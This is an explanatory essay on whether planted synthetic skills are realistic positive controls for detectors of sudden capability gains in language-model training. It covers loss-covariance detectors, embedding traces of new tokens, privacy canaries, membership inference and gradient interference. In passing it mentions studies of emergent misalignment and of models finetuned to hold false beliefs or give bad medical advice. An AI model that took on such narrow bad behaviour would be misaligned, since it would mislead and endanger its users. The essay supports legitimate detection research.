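# Are planted synthetic skills too easy to detect to serve as realistic positive controls?

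## What planted skills are for, and the objection to them

A planted skill is an artificial task that researchers deliberately add to a language model's training text. The researchers choose when the examples first appear and how many there are, so they can check whether a method for detecting newly learned abilities finds this one. The planted skill then serves as a positive control, a case that already contains the effect the method is supposed to find. The objection is that planted skills are too easy to detect. They tend to use symbols that occur nowhere else, they have little to do with the surrounding text, and each question has exactly one right answer. On this view, abilities learned from ordinary writing are much messier, and a method could detect every planted skill and still miss them.

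### Loss, checkpoints and sudden change

A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, where it processes a very large body of text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. At every position, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is one half, 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, and 10.8 when the model assigns equal probability to all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary of that size. After each batch of text, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss. Each adjustment is called a training step.

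Researchers who want to study the process afterwards save copies of the parameters along the way, called checkpoints. Pythia, a family of open models that many such studies use, has 154 checkpoints per run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the schedule as one checkpoint at the start, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

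Average loss usually falls smoothly over a training run, while single abilities can appear abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, offers one explanation. If a model learns many separate abilities, each abruptly but at a different time, the combined drops in loss can still look like a gradual decline. The best-known case is the induction head, a component that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B C and A B later appears again, the induction head uses the earlier sequence to raise the probability of C. In one much-studied set of models, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the total loss curve had only a small bump at that point.

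A transition is a period like this, in which performance or internal structure changes much faster than before and after. A detector is any procedure that uses checkpoints, losses or activations (the numbers passing through the network) to identify when a transition happened. The crudest detector looks for bumps in the slope of the total loss, and according to Barez and colleagues it misses most transitions because most are too small. Other detectors track the score on one chosen task or group examples whose losses fall at the same time. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracks the gaps between the singular values of recent parameter updates.

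Suppose a detector gives an alarm at step 40,000 of an ordinary pretraining run. The model may have been acquiring an ability that nobody had thought to test, or the alarm may have been noise. Researchers can't tell which, because nobody has a list of what the model learned and when. For the same reason, they can't tell whether a detector that gives no alarm has missed something. They can use the few natural transitions they already understand, such as induction heads, but then they know where to look before they start. Barez and colleagues make a related complaint that in nearly all the literature on early warning, researchers studied the finished mechanism first and then traced a signal for it backwards through saved checkpoints. They ask for prospective tests, where the prediction comes before the outcome.

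A planted skill serves the same purpose as the bacteria a food laboratory adds to a control sample. When the laboratory tests cheese for salmonella and no colonies grow, the cheese may be clean, or the incubator may be broken. So the technician also tests a second sample with a known strain of salmonella added. If nothing grows there either, she throws out the day's results.

### A detector that reads how losses move together

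In 2026 Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proposed a detector that needs little more than a record of losses. The researcher picks a fixed set of n examples, the probe set. At regular intervals during training she computes the model's loss on each one, and she keeps the most recent W sets of readings as a sliding window. Within the window she computes how the losses vary together:

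$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t}\big(\ell_i(t)-\bar{\ell}_i\big)\big(\ell_j(t)-\bar{\ell}_j\big)$$

ℓᵢ(t) is the loss on example i at step t, and the bar marks its average over the window. This is an ordinary covariance matrix, which Hennick and Corlouer call the "2-datapoint reduced density matrix" after an object in quantum chemistry. Its eigenvectors identify groups of examples whose losses move together, and each eigenvalue λ measures the size of that joint movement.

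Two numbers summarise the eigenvalues. The spectral heat capacity is their variance:

$$\mathrm{SHC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\big(\lambda_k-\bar{\lambda}\big)^2$$

The participation ratio, in its usual form, is an effective count of how many of them matter:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

If the losses on four examples vary independently and by equal amounts, the eigenvalues might be 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a spectral heat capacity of 0 and a participation ratio of 4. If the four losses start to vary almost in unison, the eigenvalues might become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. They still sum to 4, but the heat capacity rises to 2.43 and the participation ratio falls to about 1.2.

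*Early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a blog post by one of the paper's two authors, argues that a warning can come in advance because an ability by definition affects many examples at once. The optimiser has to find a direction in parameter space that couples those examples before it can move far along it, so for a while their losses fluctuate together although none has clearly fallen. The paper proves that the spectral heat capacity warns of second-order transitions, in which the landscape around the model flattens gradually, so that disturbances grow larger and take longer to die away. The participation ratio has no such guarantee and is used to describe the transition. A low value means that the change runs along one direction, and a high value means that it runs along many. According to the post, a heat capacity that spikes first suggests a single bottleneck, with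 other directions opening up afterwards, while a participation ratio that rises first suggests a broad plateau on which several directions loosen together.

Hennick and Corlouer validated the method in four settings. The first was deep linear networks, which are simple enough for mathematicians to largely solve on paper. The second was the formation of induction heads. The third was grokking, where a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The last was emergent misalignment, where a model trained further on narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. According to *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, the method worked in basically all of these with no tuning, and almost all the tests used transitions that the researchers could already reproduce and locate by other means.

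According to the same post, the detector can only register a change that affects the probe set. A random sample of examples covers nearly everything in a small task but not in a large corpus, where someone has to decide what to watch. A researcher who has planted a skill can put planted examples in the probe set, but can't do the same for an ability that nobody has anticipated. A commenter under the post asked whether one eigenvalue would also separate from the rest while a model learned something gradually. The arithmetic supports this concern, since losses that decline steadily together also covary. A rise in the spectral heat capacity therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a sudden change.

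### Planting a skill, step by step

A simple planted skill might be a lookup rule. The researcher reserves 32 tokens as symbols and one as an opening marker, none of which appear in the corpus. She draws up a random table that assigns one of the symbols to each of the 1,024 ordered pairs of symbols. Each four-token training example consists of the marker, two symbols and the answer from the table.

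Next she chooses when to start adding the examples and what fraction of the training tokens they make up from then on, called the planted share. Say she starts at step 20,000 with a planted share of 0.1%. If each step uses a million tokens, each step from then on contains 250 planted examples, and each entry of the table appears about once every four steps.

A model that has learned the format but not the table can only guess among 32 symbols, so its loss is ln 32, or about 3.47 nats per answer. Once it has learned the whole table, its loss is close to zero because the rule has no exceptions. This drop is large for the tokens concerned, but averaged over the million tokens in a step it is less than 0.001 nats, too small to notice in the total loss. A detector that uses the losses of single examples is much more likely to detect the drop, provided that some of those examples are planted.

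*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes one such experiment. A model with about 51 million parameters was trained on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, with examples of a planted retrieval task mixed in at a rate of 0.10. In each example, a codeword appears early in the text, and the model has to produce it again later, after other material. In one run the model got 5% of the test questions right by step 400, half of them by step 800 and 92% by step 1,000. The detector measured how many directions the output of each of the model's 128 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, varied in across 2,000 test examples. Four heads stood out, going from about 2 effective directions at step 400 to about 22 by step 800.

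### Insertion time and acquisition time

A researcher who plants a skill knows its insertion time, the training step at which planted examples first appear. She still has to measure its acquisition time, the step at which the model begins to perform the skill by some stated threshold.

The acquisition time depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. In the retrieval run just described, it is step 400 at a threshold of 5%, step 800 at 50%, and about step 1,000 at 90%. The spacing of checkpoints adds uncertainty. Baherwani and colleagues use a strict definition for a single prompt, the first step at which the correct token is the model's most likely output. They estimate that step as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passes and the one before it. Where Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the estimate can be off by up to 500 steps. They also assume in their search that once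 a model gets the prompt right, it continues to do so. They checked this assumption and it held.

Chance also affects when a model learns a skill. Baherwani and colleagues looked at five sizes of Pythia model, with ten runs of each size that started from different random parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated series of numbers, the runs succeeded at widely different steps, and some of the smaller models had still not succeeded when training ended. In a separate experiment, they controlled the data completely by training a one-layer network only on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits. The network learned the bits one by one in sudden jumps, and the order and timing varied with the random start, even though exposure began at the first step in every case.

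Planting a skill tells the researcher the earliest time the model could have started learning it. If the first example of a lookup table arrives at step 20,000, an alarm for that skill at step 15,000 must be false. For alarms after insertion, the researcher compares the time of the alarm with an acquisition time measured on test questions for the planted skill. Those questions are easy to write and mark, which is an advantage over natural abilities. Scoring has to keep the insertion and acquisition times separate, because an alarm right at insertion may be a response to strange new data, well before the model has learned any rule.

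### The objection in premises

Call an improvement that a model makes from ordinary text, with no added examples, a natural gain. The objection is an argument about whether success on planted skills carries over to natural gains:

1. Planted skills differ from natural ones in their tokens, their structure and their objective. They use new symbols, each example exercises one isolated rule, and the right answer is free of noise.
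2. These differences enlarge or isolate the signals that detectors read.
3. Natural gains lack such signals.
4. Therefore, success on planted skills does not show that a detector would find natural gains.

The first premise accurately describes the lookup table, but it need not describe every planted skill. Researchers could write a task in ordinary words or add exceptions to its rule.

The second premise is a causal claim about separability, meaning how easily a planted skill's data, loss curve, gradients or activations can be told apart from everything else in the run. An odd symbol in the data helps a detector only if it leaves a trace in whatever the detector measures. For the covariance detector, if the losses on m probe examples all fall by d nats at a steady rate across one window, they contribute an eigenvalue of about md²/12. Fifty lookup questions that each drop by 3.47 nats would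 contribute about 50. A natural gain that lowered the loss on fifty other examples by 0.1 nats each over the same window would contribute about 0.04. The spectral heat capacity depends on the squares of the eigenvalues, so it would widen the gap further. The 0.1 is an assumption, and only experiments can settle whether real natural gains are that small.

On a strict reading, the third premise means that natural gains involve no transitions at all, so a detector of transitions has nothing to find in ordinary training. On a looser reading, natural gains do include transitions, but their signals are weaker or overlap with those of other abilities the model is learning at the same time. The conclusion follows either way, but making planted skills more realistic would help only if the looser reading is right. In that case, researchers can make the planted skills fainter and less tidy until they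 resemble natural ones, much as a food laboratory can add a few cells of a wild strain to real cheese instead of a heavy dose to clear broth.

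## New tokens: how vocabulary gives a planted skill away

The lookup table's 33 reserved tokens give the planted skill parameters that almost nothing else in the run affects. A language model has an input table with a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. When a token occurs in the text, the model passes that token's row to the rest of the network. An output table, also with one row per token, turns the network's final activations into a probability for each possible next token. A token that occurs only in planted examples has its own row in both tables.

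### Rows that only the planted data trains

The optimiser adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly. If a token is missing from a batch, its input row has no influence on the loss, so the row's gradient is zero. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a token that makes up one in 120 million tokens of text occurs only about 1,660 times in a run of 200 billion tokens. In the paper's billion-parameter model, the input rows of rare tokens got shorter during training, while those of common tokens got longer.

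The input embedding rows for the lookup table's symbols receive no gradient for 20,000 steps. After that, each step includes 250 planted examples, which together use the opening marker 250 times and each of the 32 symbols about 23 times. A plot of the gradient on any of these rows would show the exact step at which the skill was inserted.

The output row also changes when the token is absent, because the model gives every token some probability at every position. The gradient of the loss on the output row of token v is

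$$\nabla_{w_v} L = \sum_i \big(p_i(v) - [y_i = v]\big)\,h_i$$

Here hᵢ is the network's final activation vector at position i, pᵢ(v) is the probability it gives to v there, and the square bracket is 1 if v came next and 0 otherwise. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) splits this sum into a pull and a push. Where v came next, training pulls its row towards hᵢ with strength 1 − pᵢ(v). At every other position, training pushes the row away from hᵢ with strength pᵢ(v). The pushes are small but matter for rare tokens. In a six-layer model, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on rare tokens was almost ten times higher with the pushes from positions where a non-rare token came next than without them.

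Suppose that by step 20,000 the model gives a reserved symbol a probability of one in 100 million at every position. The pushes from a million positions have a combined weight of 0.01. In the next step the symbol occurs 23 times, and each occurrence pulls with a weight of almost 1. The combined pull is about 2,300 times larger than the combined push and points in a different direction. The row would change direction abruptly, though it wouldn't move 2,300 times faster, because common optimisers rescale each gradient by its recent size.

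Some models use a single table for both input and output (tied embeddings). In these models, a planted symbol's row moves even before the symbol is inserted, because the row receives output gradients. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that tied tables resemble the output tables of comparable untied models more than their input tables, because output gradients dominate early in training. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that all unused tokens receive similar updates, so their output rows drift in a common direction. A planted symbol's row drifts with them until training on the symbol begins, then moves away from the group.

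Weight decay, which shrinks parameters by a small fraction at each step, is another complication. In an untied model, it moves unused input rows towards zero at a predictable rate. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, an unused row has about 55% of its original length after 20,000 steps. If a row departs from that curve, its token has occurred in training.

Land and Bartolo wanted to find tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but almost never in its training text, since these can cause garbled output. They measured the length of each token's row in the input embedding table, and the distance of its row in the output table from the average of rows known to be unused. The training data for OLMo v1.7 7B is public, so they could compare these measures with the real token counts. The measures correlated strongly with the counts across ten orders of magnitude. So how often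 a token occurred in training can be roughly estimated from the embedding tables alone.

A detector could therefore find the lookup table by comparing the embedding tables in successive checkpoints and listing the rows that had started to move differently. It would still raise an alarm if the researcher had drawn a new random answer for every example, leaving no rule to learn. A general detector might also respond to these embedding changes by accident. This could happen with one that analyses parameter updates, as the method in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* does, if those updates included the embedding tables.

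Detectors that use only losses have a related problem. When the model gives a reserved symbol a probability of one in 100 million, the loss on that symbol is 18.4 nats. The loss falls to 3.47 once the model has learned that some reserved symbol belongs in that position, and to almost zero once it has learned the table. Learning where the symbols go therefore lowers the loss by about 15 nats, while learning the table lowers it by only 3.5. The eigenvalues in Hennick and Corlouer's detector grow with the square of the drop, so if each drop filled one window, the first would produce an eigenvalue about 19 times larger than the second. The detector could even give an alarm before insertion, because the loss on these symbols starts at about 10.8 nats and rises towards 18.4 on all the planted probes together as the model learns that the symbols never occur.

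### Planted strings in privacy tests

Privacy researchers have direct evidence on how much unusual tokens help detection. They plant strings called canaries in training data, then try to infer from the trained model which ones it was trained on. This task is called membership inference, and the simplest method guesses that a text was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low.

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of canary on ten models during finetuning, the further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. Each canary was an ordinary passage with one secret token added at the end. The secret was a random token, a token rare in the dataset, a token unlikely to follow the one before it, the token to which the model gave the lowest probability, or an entirely new token. Secrets made up only 0.0027% of the data.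 The score was the share of trained-on canaries that the method identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, so guessing would score about 1%.

On GPT-2 small, random secrets scored 4.4%, the model's least likely tokens 6.6%, rare tokens 11.4% and new tokens 42.4%. On the smallest Pythia model, the score rose from 1.2% with random secrets to 60.8% with new tokens. Panda and colleagues attribute this advantage to the embedding table, because a model that has never received a gradient for a token's row predicts that token very differently from one that has. But new tokens scored highest on only seven of the ten models, and they scored lowest on Llama-3.2-1B.

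The training objective also mattered. The scores above come from runs that computed the loss only on the secret. When the researchers computed it on every token, as in pretraining, new tokens scored 1.0% on GPT-2 small and 28.2% on the largest Pythia model. On a second dataset, of restaurant descriptions, new tokens still scored between 25% and 45% under this objective, while random tokens never exceeded 7.2%. Sensitivity fell partly because the measurement averages one informative token with a passage of ordinary ones. A detector that scores only the answers to planted questions avoids that dilution.

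In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the comparison in pretraining, as one of ten experiments in a single run. They added canaries to the ends of short dialogues and found the same order, with rare tokens the easiest to detect, then the model's least likely tokens, then random ones. For rare tokens, including a text 16 times instead of once doubled the measured privacy risk. The other kinds gave a significant signal only at 16 repetitions. In a separate comparison, ordinary text that the model had seen once gave no signal. The repetition counts understate how often the model saw the rare tokens, because each one ended 4,000 different dialogues, so the model trained on it thousands of times even when each text appeared only once.

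An unusual string is easy to detect only with some kinds of test. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) reports that membership inference on a trained model improved steadily as the perplexity of the canaries rose, up to about 100,000, the level of random tokens. In a second test, which used only text that the trained model had generated, results for canaries with very high perplexity were close to chance. The model had memorised these canaries, but they had little influence on what it wrote.

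Privacy auditors have good reason to prefer conspicuous canaries, because they want to know the worst case. A positive control for a transition detector has to be representative, so conspicuousness is a flaw. Auditors have also begun to use less conspicuous strings. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes canaries that a language model writes to resemble the surrounding data, in this case company emails. A temperature setting controls how predictable the text is, and as the temperature goes to infinity, the text becomes random tokens. A researcher could plant skills at several levels of predictability and see where her detector begins to fail.

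### A baseline that never consults the model

Membership inference tests can also look more successful than they are. Researchers often don't know exactly what a large model was trained on, so they compare texts that were probably in its training set with texts that probably were not. The two groups can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers for eight such datasets. These classifiers used only the texts, and they beat the best published attack on all eight.

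The widest gap was on WikiMIA, which consists of Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and after the start of 2023. The best attack identified 43.2% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 5%. Checking only whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%, and a classifier based only on which words a page contained identified 94.7%. Three other groups had independently noticed the difference in dates. According to Panda and colleagues, later studies confirmed that such attacks succeeded mainly because the two groups of text differed.

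Matching the groups didn't fully solve the problem. In one dataset of Project Gutenberg books, both groups contained only works published between 1850 and 1910. But the site had changed its file links from .htm to .html at some point, and a blind classifier that used small differences like this in the opening text scored 55.1% at a 1% false positive rate, while the best attack scored 18.8%. Another dataset compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. There the blind classifier barely beat the best attack, 2.7% to 2.5%, which suggests that careful matching can remove most of the difference between the groups.

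The same test works for planted skills. The researcher trains a classifier to predict which sequences are planted and when they first appear, using the training text in order but no losses, weights or activations. She fits it on 80% of the examples and scores it on the rest, as Das and colleagues did, so that it can't succeed by memorising accidental word combinations. A weaker version uses only how often each token occurs in each step. For the lookup table, even this version makes no errors, because the reserved tokens never occur before step 20,000 and occur often afterwards.

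A detection result means little unless the false positive rate is very low. If one sequence in a thousand is planted, a classifier that finds all of them but also flags 1% of ordinary sequences raises about ten false alarms for every correct detection. A researcher who reports only an average score could overlook a small set of planted examples that a simple rule identifies with certainty. Das and colleagues found this pattern in a dataset of image captions, where the two groups looked alike on average but a few unusual characters appeared almost only in one of them.

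If the text-only classifier can find the insertion time, a detector that also finds it shows very little. The acquisition time is a better target because it also depends on the model's random starting parameters, as Baherwani and colleagues showed. The researcher can train several models on the same text in the same order, changing only those parameters. The text-only classifier must then produce the same output for every run. If the detector's alarms come earlier for models that learn the skill earlier, the detector is responding to something in the models.

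She can also keep the probe examples and change the model. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes running the whole procedure on a model trained on entirely different data and counting only accuracy above the level it reaches there. For a planted skill, the natural comparison is a twin run with the same seed, data order and settings but no planted data. Any alarm on the twin must have a cause other than learning the skill, such as the rising loss on unused symbols.

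### Traces that don't depend on new tokens

Planted data can be conspicuous even when its vocabulary is ordinary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that had been finetuned for narrow purposes such as believing false facts about baking or giving bad medical advice. They ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.

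When these differences were translated into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning topic, depending on the kind of model. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it wrote made its answers resemble the finetuning data, even on unrelated questions. An AI agent that had this information and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the finetuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not this information.

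Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every finetuning example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject on every input. When they removed the difference from the activations, the loss on the finetuning data rose, and in two of the three models they tested this way, the loss on ordinary text fell.

Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data weakened the traces. The team kept 40,000 finetuning examples and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agents no longer reached an average grade above 2 out of 5 in any setting. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 samples reduced the traces to the level of the original model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Finetuning on broad chat data left little or no trace in the first place.

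All of this concerns finetuning. In pretraining with a planted share of 0.1%, there are 999 ordinary tokens for every planted one, far more dilution than in any of these mixtures. A constant bias towards the planted topic would raise the loss on nearly all the training text, so it is unlikely to survive. But ordinary text never uses the input rows of new tokens, so training on more of it will not correct the changes that planted data makes to those rows.

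### Whether natural text also has sudden new words

A defender of planted skills can reply that new names and notations also enter natural text suddenly. Das and colleagues found that research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command from one conference's paper template. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the conference deadline was that month. Real vocabularies also normally contain rarely used tokens. In most models they tested, Land and Bartolo confirmed that 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely undertrained, including tokens made from internet forum usernames.

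Most pretraining runs do not present text in order of publication, although the reply is correct about how language changes. Bordt and Pawelczyk used a corpus that its developers had shuffled before training, as is common. Shuffling spreads "GPT-4" over the whole run. At a million tokens per step, a word that makes up one in 120 million tokens would occur about once every 120 steps throughout the run. Each symbol in the lookup table occurs almost 3,000 times as often, and only after a fixed point in training. Natural text comes close to this pattern only when developers train on it in chronological order or change the data mixture partway through. In a shuffled run, token counts stay nearly constant while the model acquires induction heads and many other abilities, so the text-only classifier has no change to detect.

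A planted skill can have strange content without using strange tokens. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) points out that training corpora already contain random strings such as cryptographic hashes, SSH keys and shortened web addresses. Researchers can generate unlimited new strings in the same formats, so they have matching examples that the model has never seen. A planted skill could also use tokens that the model already knows well. A very common token, at 0.8% of the corpus, occurs about 8,000 times in a million-token step, and 23 planted occurrences would increase that by only 0.3%, which would barely affect its embedding rows. A classifier that looked at sequences of several tokens could still find the planted examples, since those tokens would hardly ever appear in that order in ordinary writing.

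## Isolated structure: one skill per example against many

A planted skill written in common tokens can still be isolated from everything else the model learns. For example, learning a random lookup table and learning to predict ordinary text don't help each other. By contrast, predicting the next word of a news story may take grammar, spelling and some knowledge of the subject at once. Researchers often call an isolated skill "orthogonal" to the rest of the data, but the word has three meanings here, and a skill can be orthogonal in one sense but not the others.

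### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Two tasks have disjoint inputs if no token or other input feature occurs in both. The lookup table's reserved symbols make its inputs disjoint from ordinary text. The researcher decides whether the inputs are disjoint when she writes the examples, and can check by counting tokens.

Two tasks have orthogonal gradients if the dot product of their gradients is zero. The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Its value depends on the model as well as the data, and it changes during training.

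Two skills have orthogonal activations if the model represents them along perpendicular directions in activation space. This can be hard to see from single neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two features that each have their own neuron. If both directions rotate by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back fully recovers the two features.

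Natural features often overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which common words occurred in passages of Wikipedia. When the compression was tight, or when training included weight decay, words that tend to occur together got similar directions, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". Rare features with little correlation tend to get directions with small dot products instead. A planted symbol never occurs alongside an ordinary word, so little in the training data would lead the model to give the two similar directions.

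In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) measured how much the directions for 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, overlap in Llama models. If the directions were perpendicular, any three components would explain about 9% of the variance among them. The top three explained over 45% in a 3-billion-parameter model and over 33% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Pushing a word's representation along one scale also changed the model's ratings of the word on other scales, roughly in proportion to how closely the scales' directions aligned.

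### How a step on one task changes the loss on another

Suppose the optimiser takes a plain gradient step on task A, with learning rate η. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the effect on task B from a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses. Training on A lowers the loss on B if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) treats a negative dot product as the sign of interference that leads to forgetting. Tasks with no knowledge to share have an expected dot product of zero.

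The lookup table shows that gradients aren't always orthogonal when inputs share no tokens. Before insertion, training on ordinary text raises the loss on planted probes, so the gradients for the two have a negative dot product.

If the product were exactly zero, training on ordinary examples would not change the losses on planted ones, or vice versa. A curve of the planted loss would then reflect only the planted skill. In Hennick and Corlouer's covariance matrix, random fluctuations in the planted losses would be unrelated to those in the other losses, so the planted examples would tend to form a block with its own eigenvector. The separation would be imperfect because unrelated losses also covary when they fall during the same window.

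Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, studied a covariance without this complication. They made many small changes to a trained model's weights, keeping the overall loss low, and measured how the losses on pairs of examples varied together. They proved that the covariance between two tasks is zero if each task's loss depends on a separate set of weights. They then tested the method on a small transformer that could add and divide modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each operation to encourage separate mechanisms. Covariances were close to zero between the two tasks and much larger within each task. The examples formed two clear clusters, plus a small one for dividing zero.

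The objection is about isolated tests like this one. Adam and colleagues note that it may be unrealistic to expect networks to keep different mechanisms in disjoint weights. When they applied the method to an image classifier trained on photographs, the groups were less separate. There was no sharp boundary between dogs and other mammals, and fruit and vegetables lay between the animals and the manufactured objects.

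Two tasks can also interact when the dot product of their gradients is zero. If g_A is (1, 1) and g_B is (1, −1), the product is zero. But common optimisers rescale each parameter's gradient separately, so the step on A might be (2, 1), and its product with g_B is 1. Only tasks that use different parameters stay orthogonal under any such rescaling.

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found this sort of cancellation between two natural subjects. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing. When they trained on all four together, the whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly orthogonal throughout training, but the two subjects' gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others. When they trained on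 the subjects in turn, the mathematics score fell from 66.49 to 59.90 after the question-answering stage.

The first-order formula also omits curvature. For a change δ in the parameters, the full change in loss is g_B·δ plus a term that depends on how sharply the loss curves along δ. Near a minimum for B, g_B is close to zero, so the curvature term can dominate. A near-zero dot product for the whole model is therefore weak evidence that a planted skill is unusually isolated, since mathematics and question answering would pass the same test. Comparing the gradients module by module would be more informative.

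### Sparse parity, the clearest isolated case

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a problem in which every example requires exactly one skill. The input is a string of control bits followed by task bits. Exactly one control bit is set to 1, and it identifies the task. Each task has its own small subset of the task bits, and the answer is 1 if that subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, if task 2 uses task bits 2 and 7, the network has to learn to compute the answer from only those two task bits when control bit 2 is on.

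The main experiment had 500 tasks, each using three of 100 task bits. Task i occurred with a frequency proportional to i^−1.4, so the most common task occurred about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. When a network with one hidden layer was trained on this mixture, its loss on each task stayed on a plateau and then dropped in a reverse S, at different times for different tasks. The average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

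A control bit works much like the reserved marker that opens each lookup example. The weights attached to it get gradients only from its own task. But all 500 tasks share the task bits and the hidden layer, so even here the inputs are only partly disjoint.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured how much averaging the loss over tasks broadens the transition. With 64 parity tasks on two bits each, the transition in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's own transition. The model generally learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80. They argue that the time a model needs to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the model already knows, divided by the share of examples that require it. An isolated planted skill gets nearly all its training signal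 from the planted examples and little help from skills the model already has.

Minniti and colleagues also built 32 tasks that each combined a private parity with one shared by all of them. The combination rule was NAND, which gives 0 only when both parities are 1. A model that has learned neither parity has a loss of about 0.81 bits. Learning the private parity lowers the loss to 0.5 bits, because that parity alone determines the answer for half of the inputs, and the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for the rest. The loss on one task they highlight showed two transitions. It paused near 0.5 bits after the first, then fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

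### Single-skill and multi-skill tokens

Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models also learn in discrete units, which they call quanta. Under this hypothesis, some tokens depend on a single quantum and others on several. They call these tokens monogenic and polygenic, after the genetics terms for traits that depend on one gene or many.

The answer to a lookup question is close to a single-skill token once the model knows the format, while "Paris" after "The capital of France is" could be a multi-skill token. Suppose a model first learns that a place name comes next and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001. It then learns that the place must be a capital city, which raises the probability to 0.02, and finally learns the fact itself, which raises it to 0.9. The loss on "Paris" falls from 6.9 nats to 3.9 and then to 0.1, and the two drops might be far apart in training.

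To see which kind is more common, Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of several Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. They compared finished models, so the results are only indirect evidence about when a single model learns things during training.

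The researchers tried to find the units by grouping tokens with similar gradients. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, computed the gradient for each, and sorted them into 400 clusters. Many clusters matched a recognisable behaviour, such as continuing a numerical sequence, though most involved predicting the same token each time. The procedure assigns each token to a single cluster, which assumes that one unit explains each token, an assumption the paper calls "likely unrealistic".

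The paper is also cautious about the hypothesis as a whole. A sharp drop on one token could be noise, since there was only one run per model size, and gradual improvement could occur without any hidden steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the hypothesis usually treats skills as independent and additive, and leaves the dependencies between them largely unexplored. Whether or not natural abilities pass through transitions, the distinction between single-skill and multi-skill tokens is still useful for describing planted data, because the researcher knows how many skills each answer requires.

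### How overlap flattens a loss curve

A simple model of a sudden drop is a sigmoid:

$$L(t) = L_0 - \frac{D}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)/w}}$$

The loss falls by D in total, the drop is centred on step t₀, and w sets its width. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4w steps. The curve is steepest at t₀, where it falls by D/(4w) per step. If the loss on a lookup answer falls by 3.47 nats in total and w is 200 steps, the steepest fall is about 0.0043 nats per step.

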